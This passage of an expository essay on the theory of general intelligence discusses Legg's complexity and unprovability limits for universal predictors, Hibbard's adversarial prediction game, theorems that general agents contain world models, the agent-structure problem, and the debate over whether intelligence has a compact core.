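There are $2^{n+1}-1$ programs of at most $n$ bits, so writing the count takes up to $n+1$ bits, plus about $2\log_2 (n+1)$ bits to mark where the number ends. For $n = 1{,}000$, the total is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code. The simplest predictor in $P_n$ therefore has a description length between $n$ and $n + O(\log n)$, up to a constant.

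No general method can compute the count. If one could, a predictor could contain that method and the value of $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, and compute the count instead of storing it. For large $n$, this predictor would be far shorter than Theorem 4.3 allows.

Legg concludes that no elegant and highly general theory of computable prediction exists, and that complex theories would be so hard to analyse that research on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. The first conclusion follows if "elegant" means short. The second is doubtful, because nearly all the bits in his own construction belong to a single number, and the rest of the program has one mechanism, which took only a few sentences to explain. A predictor in $P_n$ must have a long description, but it need not contain many different skills or any knowledge of the world.

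### Why no one can prove that a predictor is general enough

Legg also proves (Theorem 7.1) that for any consistent formal system (a set of axioms with rules for deriving proofs) rich enough to express statements of the form "$p$ is in $P_n$", there is a number $m$ such that the system cannot prove any of these statements for any $n$ above $m$, although infinitely many of them are true. This result does not depend on how hard complex programs are to understand.

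To prove this, Legg considers a program that searches through all the proofs in the system. If it finds a proof that some program is in $P_n$, it prints that program and stops. The search program contains the axioms, code for listing proofs and the number $n$. Suppose the axioms and code take 900 bits and $n$ is 1,000. Writing $n$ in a form that shows where it ends takes about 18 bits, so the search program is about 918 bits long. If it prints a predictor $p$, then $K(p)$ is at most 918, because the search program produces $p$. But $p$ is in $P_{1000}$, so $K(p)$ must be more than $1000 - c$. If the constant $c$ is less than 82, these bounds contradict each other, so the search never finds a proof. As $n$ grows, the length of the search program grows only logarithmically, while the required complexity grows linearly, so for large enough $n$ the contradiction arises whatever the constants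 are.

The argument has the same structure as Gregory Chaitin's 1970s version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. As Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff explain, Chaitin showed that a formal system whose axioms are true cannot prove that any particular string has a description length above some limit $N$. $N$ exceeds the description length of the system itself by at most a constant. By Theorem 4.3, a proof that $p$ is in $P_n$ would also prove that $K(p)$ is greater than $n - c$. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof once $n - c$ exceeds $N$.

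Legg puts $m$ "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but gives no calculation. In 1998 Panu Raatikainen raised an objection to Chaitin's interpretation that applies here too. For any given formal system, a suitable reference machine makes Chaitin's limit zero, while another makes it as large as one likes. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff accept the mathematics but reply that such machines are very unnatural, and that mathematical models seldom exclude every pathological case. They also cite a 2005 result of Calude and Jürgensen, who showed that as formulas of a related class get longer, the probability that one is provable tends to zero, while the probability that it is true stays above a fixed positive level. Raatikainen's objection does little to weaken Legg's theorem. If changing from one ordinary machine to another moves $m$ by a few hundred bits,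 there is still a limit, though it might be 700 or 1,500 instead of 1,000.

Legg's theorem concerns only proofs that a predictor is competent over a whole class of sequences, although he writes that incompleteness limits the mathematical study of "intelligent systems in general". It does not rule out a proof that a system will never do some particular thing. In the construction with the built-in count, one can prove that if the count is right, the program is in $P_n$. The missing step is a proof that the count is right. Adding the correct count to the axioms would make the whole statement provable, but there is no general method for finding that count. One can still prove other things about the program without knowing the count. For example, whenever it gives an answer, it is either following a program that agrees with everything it has read or outputting a fixed default symbol. Rice's theorem,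 which limits what a general method can decide about programs, concerns a separate question.

The same distinction came up in a 2006 debate on Legg's blog, which Hibbard describes in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*. Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a design for an AI whose friendliness could be proved, replied that he was trying to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sides with Legg, arguing that intentions must be implemented in the physical world, so a proof about them requires a proof that the AI can keep to a constraint there. This is a fair point about damaged or faulty hardware. But keeping to a constraint may require much less ability than succeeding at every task in a large class, and Theorem 7.1 applies only to succeeding at every task.

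### Which sequences demand a complex predictor?

A sequence with a long description may still be easy to learn. Take a random string of a million bits followed by 0s forever. This sequence takes about a million bits to describe, yet a program that always guesses 0 learns it, because mistakes on the first million bits don't count under the definition. In this example, the complex part of the sequence is over before the predictor succeeds. *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), gives an example where the complexity never ends. A short program can learn any sequence that eventually repeats, by testing possible starting points and lengths for the repeating block in order until one fits. It can do this even if the block is a random string of a million bits, in which case the rest of the sequence, from any point on, still takes about a million bits to describe.

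At the other extreme, Legg proved that for every $n$ there is a single sequence, of complexity about $n$, that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. The proof uses a predictor that counts the mistakes of every predictor shorter than $n$ bits and copies whichever has made the fewest so far. Like any predictor, it has a sequence on which it is always wrong. At each step of that sequence, the short predictor it copies is wrong too. Since there are only finitely many short predictors, the lowest mistake count keeps rising, so every one of them makes infinitely many mistakes.

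Seeing more of such a sequence does not help a short predictor, because it can already read any amount of it. The predictor lacks information that it cannot get from the sequence, so the lower bound applies to the learning rule. If the code of a learning rule takes 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes), the rule will be wrong forever on some sequence whose description is only slightly longer than the code. A trained system that has learned from other data may have a much higher description length, so the bound leaves room for it to predict more sequences, though it cannot learn every sequence either.

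These difficult sequences all take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg's Lemma 6.2 shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first $n$ symbols in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all sufficiently large $n$. After reading $n$ symbols, the predictor runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It keeps the programs that have reproduced those $n$ symbols and printed at least one more, then predicts the next symbol from the first of these programs in a fixed order. For any sequence in the class, the predictor eventually keeps a program that computes it fast enough. Only finitely many programs come earlier in the order, and any of those that prints a different sequence drops out at its first mismatch.

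The argument also works with limits other than $2^n$ steps. A limit of $2^{2^n}$, for example, would make the predictor very slightly longer and enormously slower. AIXI*tl* can be short for a similar reason: it only has to match programs that run within a time limit. So if only complex predictors can learn a sequence, every program that computes it must keep exceeding any such limit.

Hibbard compares this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations in its history, a number that $2^n$ exceeds for every $n$ above 400. He therefore thinks it reasonable to call Legg's short program an elegant universal predictor for any sequence that our universe could generate. On this reading, a predictor needs to be complex only to handle sequences that our universe could not generate.

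The short predictor is also impossible to run in practice. Trying $2^{n+1}$ programs for $2^{n+1}$ steps each takes about $2^{2n+2}$ steps, so predicting the 101st symbol would take about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps. The predictor can also need a lot of data, because it does not try a million-bit program until it has read a million symbols. Legg's definition does not account for running time or the amount of data needed.

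### When the predictor's time is limited

Legg considers ways to make the problem more realistic. Limiting the time allowed for computing the sequences makes the problem trivial, because one short predictor can then learn them all. Limiting the memory of the machine that generates a sequence has the same effect, since a machine with finite memory can only produce sequences that eventually repeat. He suggests limiting both the sequences and the predictors, and perhaps also measuring how quickly a predictor learns, but notes that this makes the analysis much harder.

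The original construction gives part of the answer. Suppose a short predictor takes at most 1,000 steps to make each guess. Running it and flipping its answer takes only slightly more than 1,000 steps per symbol, so the sequence on which it always fails is simple and takes little computation. A short predictor can therefore be general only if it is slower than some of the processes it predicts. More precisely, a predictor that learns every sequence that can be described in at most $n$ bits and computed in at most $T$ steps per symbol must either have a description of about $n$ bits or sometimes take about $T$ steps or more to make a guess.

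Nobody has shown how much slower a general predictor must be than the programs whose sequences it learns. Trying every program of up to $n$ bits is slower by a factor of roughly $2^n$, which is impractical for all but tiny programs. Hibbard leaves open whether some predictor could both run in our universe and learn every sequence that our universe can generate. The construction gives a partial answer. For any predictor that runs here, there is a sequence that takes only slightly more computation than the predictor itself, and the predictor will fail on it if the machine producing the sequence can do that extra computation. But the construction doesn't exclude a short and fairly fast predictor that learns every sequence computable in, say, a thousandth of the predictor's own computing time.

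Hibbard studied a version of the problem in which the sequence comes from an opponent, called an evader, that can see the predictions. The evader wins a round if its symbol differs from the predictor's guess. He proved that for any computable time limit there is a predictor that learns to predict every evader that runs within the limit, and an evader that learns to evade every predictor that does. In each case the winner has enough computing power to simulate every such opponent, so Hibbard describes the game as an arms race in computing resources. A player who chose truly at random would win half the rounds against anyone, but a sufficiently powerful opponent can learn to predict a program that only imitates random choice.

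These proofs require enormous computing power, so Hibbard also ran experiments with modest programs that used lookup tables to learn an opponent's habits. A program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually got all the resources and kept them, although adding more random choices could make the game stable. Experiments with two simple kinds of program are slight evidence about intelligent systems in general, but the result agrees with the theory that greater computing power can be decisive in such contests without a longer program.

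*The IMP game* (2016) develops the idea into a single framework for learning against an adversary, ordinary learning and the approximation of one formal language by another. In a different direction, Hibbard proposed in 2011 to measure an agent's intelligence by the opponents it could defeat in the prediction game. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates the idea behind this proposal, that intelligence depends on how fast the defeated opponents' running times grow, from Hibbard's particular way of measuring that growth. The paper describes Hibbard's method as somewhat arbitrary and surveys alternatives. Under measures of this kind, an agent can become more intelligent by computing for longer, with very little change to its code.

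### From predictors to agents

Legg extends his results to agents that learn from rewards, on the grounds that such an agent has to predict, explicitly or implicitly, which actions will bring rewards. This step is easy to make exact for environments that generate a sequence and reward the agent whenever its action matches the next symbol. If an agent eventually earns every reward, for every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then a fixed amount of extra code turns it into a predictor by treating its actions as guesses. By Theorem 4.3, the agent's own complexity must therefore be at least about $n$. Theorem 7.1 carries over in the same way, so beyond some level nobody can prove that an agent meets this standard. These results apply only to agents that must succeed in every environment of this kind, and an agent could do well at many other tasks without meeting that condition.

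An average-case standard changes the result completely. On the universal measure $\Upsilon$ from *Universal Intelligence*, failing in one environment costs an agent no more than that environment's weight. The following calculation is an original estimate, not a published theorem, and readers should check it. Take a computable agent $\pi$ of complexity $K$, and an environment that contains a copy of $\pi$. At step $k$ the environment gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ if the action differs from what $\pi$ would do, and otherwise gives nothing. The agent $\pi$ earns 0 in this environment, while an agent that always does something else earns a total of 1. The environment needs at most $K + c$ bits to describe, so its weight is at least $2^{-(K+c)}$. If $V^*_\mu$ is the best possible score in the environment $\mu$ taken separately, then

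$$\sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^*_\mu - \Upsilon(\pi) \;\ge\; 2^{-(K+c)}$$

To keep this shortfall below a small number $\varepsilon$, the agent needs a complexity of at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon) - c$ bits. For a shortfall of one in a million, this is about 20 bits minus a constant. By contrast, learning every sequence of complexity up to a million takes about a million bits. Both results use the same construction, but a failure adds very little to the shortfall, whereas it disqualifies an agent that must learn every such sequence.

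The figure of 20 bits is only a minimum. An agent that short would fail in a vast number of environments besides the one built to defeat it. No agent, moreover, can fully meet the standard of comparison. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is 0, and another gives a reward of 1 if that action is 1. Every agent loses something in at least one of them. If each environment takes 19 bits or fewer to describe, every agent, however complex, falls short of the standard by more than one in a million.

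It is fairer to compare a computable agent with AIXI, which has the highest score that a single agent can reach. In 2008 Legg knew of no theorem that limited how close a computable agent could come to that score. A second original argument, which also needs checking, suggests that there is no such limit, at least if the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. A finite number of environments carry almost all the weight in $\Upsilon$, and in each of them almost all the reward that AIXI can expect arrives within some finite number of steps. An agent that followed a table of AIXI's actions for those steps would therefore score almost as much as AIXI. The table is finite, so some program contains it, but the argument gives no indication of how long the shortest such program would be.

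## What must a generally capable agent contain?

An agent that followed a long enough table of AIXI's actions would score almost as well as AIXI, though it would only be looking up entries. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. In his thought experiment, a judge types messages to a machine that stores a sensible reply to every conversation short enough to fit into the test. At each turn, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It passes the test, but Block thought it plainly unintelligent, because the people who wrote the replies did all the thinking. If the table is a fair example, we can't infer anything about what an agent contains from what it can do, and there is no minimum that a generally capable agent must contain.

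### The size of the lookup table

Suppose the judge can send 1,000 bits in total, or 125 characters. The table then needs an entry for each of about $10^{301}$ inputs. Seth Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the universe can have performed is $10^{120}$. Even if each operation had filled in one entry, the table would cover only inputs of up to about 50 characters. Leaving out gibberish doesn't help much. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that written English carries roughly one bit per letter. A table with $10^{301}$ entries would therefore cover about 1,000 letters of ordinary English, or a minute or two of speech.

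The computer scientists Stuart Shieber (2007) and Scott Aaronson (2011) answered Block with this kind of count. The table is logically possible, but no machine of feasible size could hold it. Each further bit of conversation doubles the number of entries, whereas a program that works out its replies needs little more memory than it takes to store the conversation. So a machine of limited size that passes a long test must use a method far more compact than a table, one that exploits regularities in what people say.

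The reply works only if the limit applies to the machine's actual size. If a short program can hold the conversation, a slightly longer one can print the whole table by running the first program on every possible input. The table then has a short description, even though nothing could store the table itself. The reply also leaves open whether the compact method is reasoning or a large collection of tricks.

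### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, which is an approximation of how the environment's next state depends on its present state and the action taken. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

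A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal asks for a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine by a fixed series of steps or finds an engineer and reports the fault. An agent $\pi$ qualifies as general, up to depth $n$ and with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$

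$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

where $P(\psi \mid \pi)$ is the agent's chance of achieving the goal, and the maximum is the best chance that any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. This is a worst-case standard.

The theorem states that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can estimate each transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

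$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot presses a button that opens a door half the time, and it can achieve its goal in two ways. If it turns left first, the door must open on at most $k$ of the next 50 presses. If it turns right first, the door must open on more than $k$. Each press takes two subgoals, one for pressing the button and one for the required outcome, and the first action adds another, so the goal's depth is 101. Nothing the robot does later affects how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which way to turn, and to choose well it has to know which result is more likely.

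When $k$ is 24, turning right succeeds 56% of the time and turning left 44%. When $k$ is 25, the percentages are reversed. In both cases, the worse choice would reduce the robot's chance of success by a fifth, which is more than a failure rate of 0.1 allows. The robot must therefore switch from right to left at exactly 25, and someone watching it can infer that the door opens on about 25 presses in 50. This estimate is approximate, because probabilities close to 0.5 would produce the same switch, but more presses would make it more precise.

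Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, reveals the door's probability to within 0.075 if it meets that standard up to a depth of 901. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 and $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so an agent can meet the standard without knowing whether such an event can happen at all.

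Richens and colleagues also showed that agents need no world model if they pursue only immediate goals, where the next state has to be a desired one. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, and the same action may be best whether it succeeds 90% of the time or 20%. The proof uses the case where all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so no method could recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from the agent's choices.

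The researchers tested a simplified version of the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and hardly changed at greater depths. For those with the least training, it stayed above 0.15 at every depth. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked when the agents did well on average.

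This is good evidence that the recovery method tolerates weak agents. But these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the result isn't evidence that agents develop world models without being built to. For other designs, the evidence is the theorem, which covers every agent that meets the standard, however it works inside. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model for planning.

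### Random choices, hidden states and single transitions

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random. An agent that tossed a coin between left and right would reveal nothing about the door, but would still achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every either-or goal. The extension therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Its bound is also looser, at about 0.12 for the door instead of 0.075.

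Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Written out in full, the goal about 50 presses is a list of about $10^{15}$ alternative sequences of openings and failures. The new proof uses goals with only two alternatives, such as "the door opens on the next press" and "the door stays shut for the next seven presses". If the door opens with probability 0.2, seven failures in a row have a probability of about 0.21, so an optimal agent prefers them to a single success. Eight failures have a probability of about 0.17, so it then prefers the single success. From this switch, an observer can work out that the door's probability of opening lies between about 0.188 and 0.204. With such goals, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the original general bound, but for agents that aren't optimal this proof too requires a failure rate below one half.

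The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It covers environments where the agent sees only part of the state, and even ones where every state looks the same. But the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. It can wander at random until the required events have happened, because the goals have no time limit. It only has to know which alternative was more likely when it took its first action. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. No one has worked out how much an agent would need to know in the cases between these extremes.

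Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider it unrealistic to require that an agent do well on every goal. They certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition. Here the agent chooses between a goal with exactly $r$ successes in $n$ trials and one with exactly $r+1$. If it passes, the estimate of the transition probability $p$ is off by at most

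$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta\,p\,(1-p)\right)$$

For the door with 50 trials and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.044. The first term in the brackets falls as $1/n$, but the second does not fall. With many trials, neighbouring counts become almost equally likely, so an agent with a 10% allowance can choose either across a wide range of counts. The bound for this door never goes below 0.031. For goals deeper than about 500, the original theorem gives a tighter bound.

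Certification also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so the method checks an agent's knowledge against facts the examiner already has. Lu and colleagues demonstrated it in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, an agent planning with an incomplete model reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions. These agents also had explicit models, so the demonstration mainly shows that the method can find the accurate parts of a known kind of model.

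The proposition "General agents are not universal", from the same paper, states that any agent that isn't optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. In the proof, the agent repeats a goal at which it is slightly worse than the best possible agent. If its success rate is 99% of the best agent's each time, its chance of succeeding at all of 230 repetitions is less than 10% of the best agent's. This is a realistic concern for systems that make occasional mistakes, but the proof assumes that the agent handles each repetition exactly as it would handle the goal alone.

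The proposition also covers only agents that choose actions using the current state and the goal, without remembering what they have done. A more basic problem for these agents is that they cannot press a button on one visit to a room and leave it alone on the next. The proposition does not contradict the original theorem, because the theorem allows agents to use their whole history and fixes a maximum depth in advance.

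### How complex does this make the agent?

Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as equivalent, in terms of information, to learning an accurate world model. One can restate this in terms of description length, though the restatement is original and readers should check it. Let $W$ be the full list of recovered probabilities. A short program can compute $W$ by giving the agent one goal after another and noting its choices, so

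$$K(\text{agent}) \ge K(W) - c$$

where $c$ covers the recovery program and a few details such as the depth. In the other direction, a program that contains a description of the environment and a general planning method can work out a good action for any goal. The simplest qualifying agent therefore has a description length of at most $K(\text{environment})$ plus a constant. Between them, these limits tie the complexity of the agent to the complexity of its world.

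Suppose a world has 1,000 states and two actions, and each action in each state leads to one of two known states with a probability unrelated to all the others. An agent that reveals each of the 2,000 probabilities to within 0.075 has to distinguish about seven values for each, which takes at least 5,600 bits in total. A grid of a million squares, where every move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, has a thousand times as many states, but a few lines of code describe it. A short program can therefore be general in the grid, though it might be extremely slow because it would have to plan from the basic rules each time. The theorem sets no minimum complexity for general agents regardless of their world.

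This lower bound applies to the trained system, whereas Legg's applies to learning rules. In the either-or goals, the first action commits the agent to one option, so the agent must have information about the relevant probability before it acts. A learning rule cannot have this information before it has any experience of the environment, but even a short rule can produce a qualifying agent by learning from experience.

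The roboticist Rodney Brooks took an opposing view in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that agents can produce all intelligent behaviour by continually sensing and acting, without any explicit representation of their surroundings. For example, a robot that can see a wall doesn't need to store a map of it. On this view, an agent could be much simpler than its world because it could sense information when it needed it.

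Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without learning a world model. Part of Brooks's position is compatible with this. He objected to explicit representations, whereas the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information. The result about immediate goals supports him on simple reactive behaviour. An agent that could press the button a few dozen times before committing itself would also not need to know in advance how often the door opens, but the either-or goals prevent such trials by making the first action decisive.

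How much a real agent must know in advance therefore depends on how often it has to make a decision before it can observe what it needs to know. Some real decisions are like this, such as whether to operate on a patient, who can't be returned to the same state fifty times to test the options. But the theorem's proof relies on returning to the same state repeatedly, so it doesn't directly cover these decisions either. The theorem gives strong reason to think that planning far ahead requires knowledge of the world, but it doesn't establish how much of that knowledge an agent can learn as it acts outside the idealised environments the theorem assumes.

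### Does capable behaviour imply an agent-like structure?

People expect an agent to contain more than a world model. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) developed one version of this question, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) described what a theorem about it might look like. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent's structure has three parts: a world model that it updates with observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose among those results.

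The proposed theorem begins with a large set of possible policies and a varied set of environments. The variety matters because a simple trick can be enough in a narrow set. For example, an agent can escape from any maze without loops by following the left-hand wall. One runs every policy in every environment and discards those that perform poorly or have descriptions that are too long. The length limit excludes lookup tables, but it can't be so strict that no capable policy is left. Altair hopes to show that the remaining policies must have more and more agent structure as the running time grows, the required performance rises and the length limit tightens. Ideally, the theorem would take a machine learning model's number of parameters, running time and performance, and give the least amount of agent structure the model could have.

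Nobody has proved this, and Altair says it is not yet even a conjecture, because its most important terms, including the amount of agent structure, are undefined. The size limit has to apply to the policy as written out because, as with Block's table, a limit on Kolmogorov complexity would not exclude a table that a short program can generate. Altair also suggests excluding tables by enlarging the set of environments until a finite table no longer has the entries it needs.

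Altair's list of possible results includes one that successful policies contain a model of their environment. The theorem from 2025 proves a version of this, but it doesn't establish the rest of the structure. A small lookup table can do perfectly well on all the either-or goals that the proof uses. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 1,900 transitions to a different state. With 50 trials each, the table needs about 95,000 one-bit entries for the first actions, plus 380 entries for the best move from each state towards each other state, which take up about 12 kilobytes in total. The table contains a world model in the theorem's sense, since an observer could recover the transition probabilities from it, but it never plans. A table for every possible goal up to depth 101 would again be impossibly large, so a size limit might force an agent to plan if it had to achieve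 all of those goals.

The answer would affect how far anyone can generalise from a test. *Behavior versus structure*, a wiki entry on the problem, explains that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not continue on others, whereas an agent-like structure would produce it generally. A disproof would also be informative, and Altair would find it as exciting as a proof. Wentworth thinks a disproof should argue that nothing close to the claim is true, because a counterexample that works only under very specific conditions might show that the problem needs a better description.

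A system could also fall between a planner and a single giant table, with many small mechanisms that each handle some of the situations it meets. The title of a March 2026 post, listed on the GreaterWrong forum's *Agent-Structure Problem* page, describes language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits. Such a system could fit within a size limit and pass demanding tests without having one world model, one planner and one set of values that a person could find and examine.

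## Does general intelligence have a compact core or many different parts?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether general intelligence rests on one or a few simple mechanisms (the compact-core view) or needs many different specialised mechanisms working together (the many-parts view). A capable system made of many small mechanisms would be hard to describe exactly, and even harder to prove things about.

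The number of mechanisms in an intelligence is separate from the length of its description. The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* counts an intelligence as compact if it isn't a combination of many narrow problem-solvers. The essay denies that AIXI is compact in this sense, even though AIXI's definition is very short. By contrast, Legg's predictor with a built-in count has a long description but only one mechanism.

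### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum in physics or fitness in biology. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's more basic traits, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". He leaned against this view, partly because the intelligence of humans, animals and neural networks all looks messy. He didn't count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, just as he wouldn't count physics as a simple theory of biology.

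People can deal with many problems that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that intelligence relies on some general principle. Ngo accepted this as evidence for the other side but thought it weak. An animal can also be fit in a place where its ancestors never lived, but that doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued that because Occam's razor is a basic principle of reasoning, people should expect intelligence to have a simple mathematical theory. Ngo replied that intelligence need not be simple just because it enables people to understand simple things. He compared it to mathematics, which can analyse tic-tac-toe completely but is much more complicated than the game. His analogy shows that the inference doesn't follow, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence is complex. The appeal to Occam's razor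 is also weaker than it looks, because a simple hypothesis can predict a complicated result, as when natural selection explains the existence of organisms that no one can describe simply.

Ngo also pointed out that most human reasoning consists of intuitive links between vague concepts, which is nothing like mathematics. Kosoy answered that a mathematical theory of reasoning need not appear in the reasoner's thoughts. A mathematician can fully understand a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from rewards, even though nothing in the algorithm's memory describes the mathematics behind it.

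Ngo and Kosoy also disagreed about what a theory of intelligence would be good for. Ngo expected an abstract theory to be like the theory of evolution, which predicts that species evolve faster when they have predators but doesn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy replied that a theory of evolution might help someone build a better evolution, and that building a better bird would require a model of birds, which would be much messier. She also thought that people who build something from scratch need more theory than people who modify an existing animal. Car makers, for example, use thermodynamics partly because a fault might make cars explode too rarely for testing to reveal it. Her best example was cryptography, which looked too messy for useful theory in the 1960s. Cryptographers still can't prove that most of their protocols are secure, but they can show that many are secure if a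 few well-studied conjectures are true.

Abram Demski, who worked on mathematical theories of agency at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought such theories were worth pursuing even if rationality is more like fitness than momentum, as he believed it was. Biologists have gained a great deal from evolutionary theory, including kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that people make complicated things by stacking one abstraction on another, which works only if each layer gives almost exact predictions. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python, for example, doesn't have to think about how the processor does it. Shah doubted that a theory as imprecise as current explanations of the Industrial Revolution could support further layers in this way.

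Demski answered that security arguments rarely need exact predictions. They need a few assumptions, each of which is very likely to be true. For example, a proof that a program can't open a certain file doesn't require a prediction of what the program will do instead. But Demski's argument depends on finding suitable assumptions about an intelligent system, and neither side had shown that this can be done.

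Ngo later narrowed his doubt to the idea of perfect rationality. Biologists can compare the fitness of two organisms, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything, and he suspected that theories of ideal agents had a similar defect. Demski replied that much of the recent work was about reasoning with limited computing power, and that the researchers doing it were sceptical of the ideal. Leike and Hutter's results give Ngo some support, since AIXI is optimal only relative to an arbitrarily chosen reference machine.

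### Arguments for a compact core

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* defines the compact hypothesis as the claim that some algorithms work efficiently on all or most real-world problems without being collections of narrow ones. The efficiency requirement matters because random guessing eventually solves any problem with finitely many possible answers. Some, including the AI alignment writer Thane Ruthenis, think that a single general algorithm underlies general intelligence. If so, improving that algorithm should improve performance in many fields at once.

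Much of the case for a compact core rests on the history of science. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen recalls that stars, planets and comets seemed to have nothing in common until Newton explained their motions with one law of gravity. Quantum mechanics did something similar for the chemical elements. These examples show that a phenomenon that looks hopelessly complicated can have a simple explanation, but they don't show how often this happens, since anyone making such a list will remember the successes.

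Nielsen's position is more moderate than his examples might suggest. He doesn't believe that anyone will find a program for artificial intelligence of up to a thousand lines, but he recommends acting as though one exists, because optimists try more things. He also likes the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some developments in AI might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away", and concludes that AI will need many simple and powerful ideas. A hundred simple ideas would be much more than a single algorithm, though people might still understand every one of them.

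*Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a still weaker claim, that people could in principle understand intelligence. It reasons that scientists who declared something beyond understanding have usually been wrong, and that intelligence has visible structure and regularities. This could all be true even if intelligence had a thousand parts. Poggio Lab, the group led by the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio at MIT, argues that evolution and engineering have each produced intelligence and that the same principles probably explain both, though it concedes that nobody has yet stated them. Those principles might instead concern learning in general, and so explain how brains and networks acquire their abilities without implying that either is simple.

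In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) says he thinks intelligence has a simple core that nobody has discovered yet. He returns to a scenario once common in discussions of AI risk, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to vastly superhuman in days, weeks or perhaps months. Many researchers now consider this scenario outdated because progress has depended on enormous networks and data centres. But the size of today's systems is poor evidence against Byrnes, because inefficient methods would need large systems whether or not an efficient method exists. For the same reason, it is hard to say what could count against his view until someone finds the core or a great many people fail to find it.

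Y Combinator's interview *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) has a chapter on whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines of code. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the interview, Chollet thinks it might take fewer, with the program working on a large knowledge base in a way that resembles the scientific method. If a line averages 40 characters, 10,000 lines come to 400,000 characters, about the length of a novel, and a few people could read and discuss every line. The estimate doesn't include the knowledge base, which could be any size.

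Chollet's company, Ndea, is trying to build such a system. It looks for the shortest symbolic program that explains the data, instead of adjusting the numbers in a network to fit it. Chollet, the best-known advocate of this approach, gives it a 10–15% chance of success, according to Summify.

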